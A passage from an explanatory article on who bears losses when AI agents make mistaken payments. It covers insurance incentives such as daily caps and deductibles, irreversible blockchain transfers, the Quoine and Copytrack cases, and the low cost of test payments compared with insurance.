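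An insurer could also encourage limits, for example by charging less to insure an agent with a daily cap or by making the user bear the first $50 of each loss. Full cover without these conditions could discourage them, since neither the user nor the provider would save much by preventing mistakes.

### Payments nobody can reverse

Quoine was technically able to reverse the trades because its customers' balances were entries in its own database, but the contract barred it from doing so. On a public blockchain, an owner whose agent makes a mistake usually has to persuade the recipient to return the money or go to court to recover it.

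That sometimes works. The Singapore judges mention a 2018 Canadian case in which a company called Copytrack mistakenly sent an investor ether worth about C$400,000 instead of Copytrack's own tokens. The investor passed the ether on to others, and the court allowed Copytrack to trace and recover it. But Copytrack knew whom it had paid, whereas the person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens was known only by a username and sold them within about 15 minutes.

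A rule that makes the AI company liable would still help the owner of such a wallet if there is a company to sue. There may not be one if the owner set up an open-source agent, as Pash did. Compensation would then have to come from collateral or insurance arranged before the payment.

Preventing a loss is often cheaper than insuring against it. At the 2% rate in the researchers' example, insuring the importer's $200,000 payment would have cost $4,000, while a test payment to the abandoned wallet would have exposed the mistake for $20.
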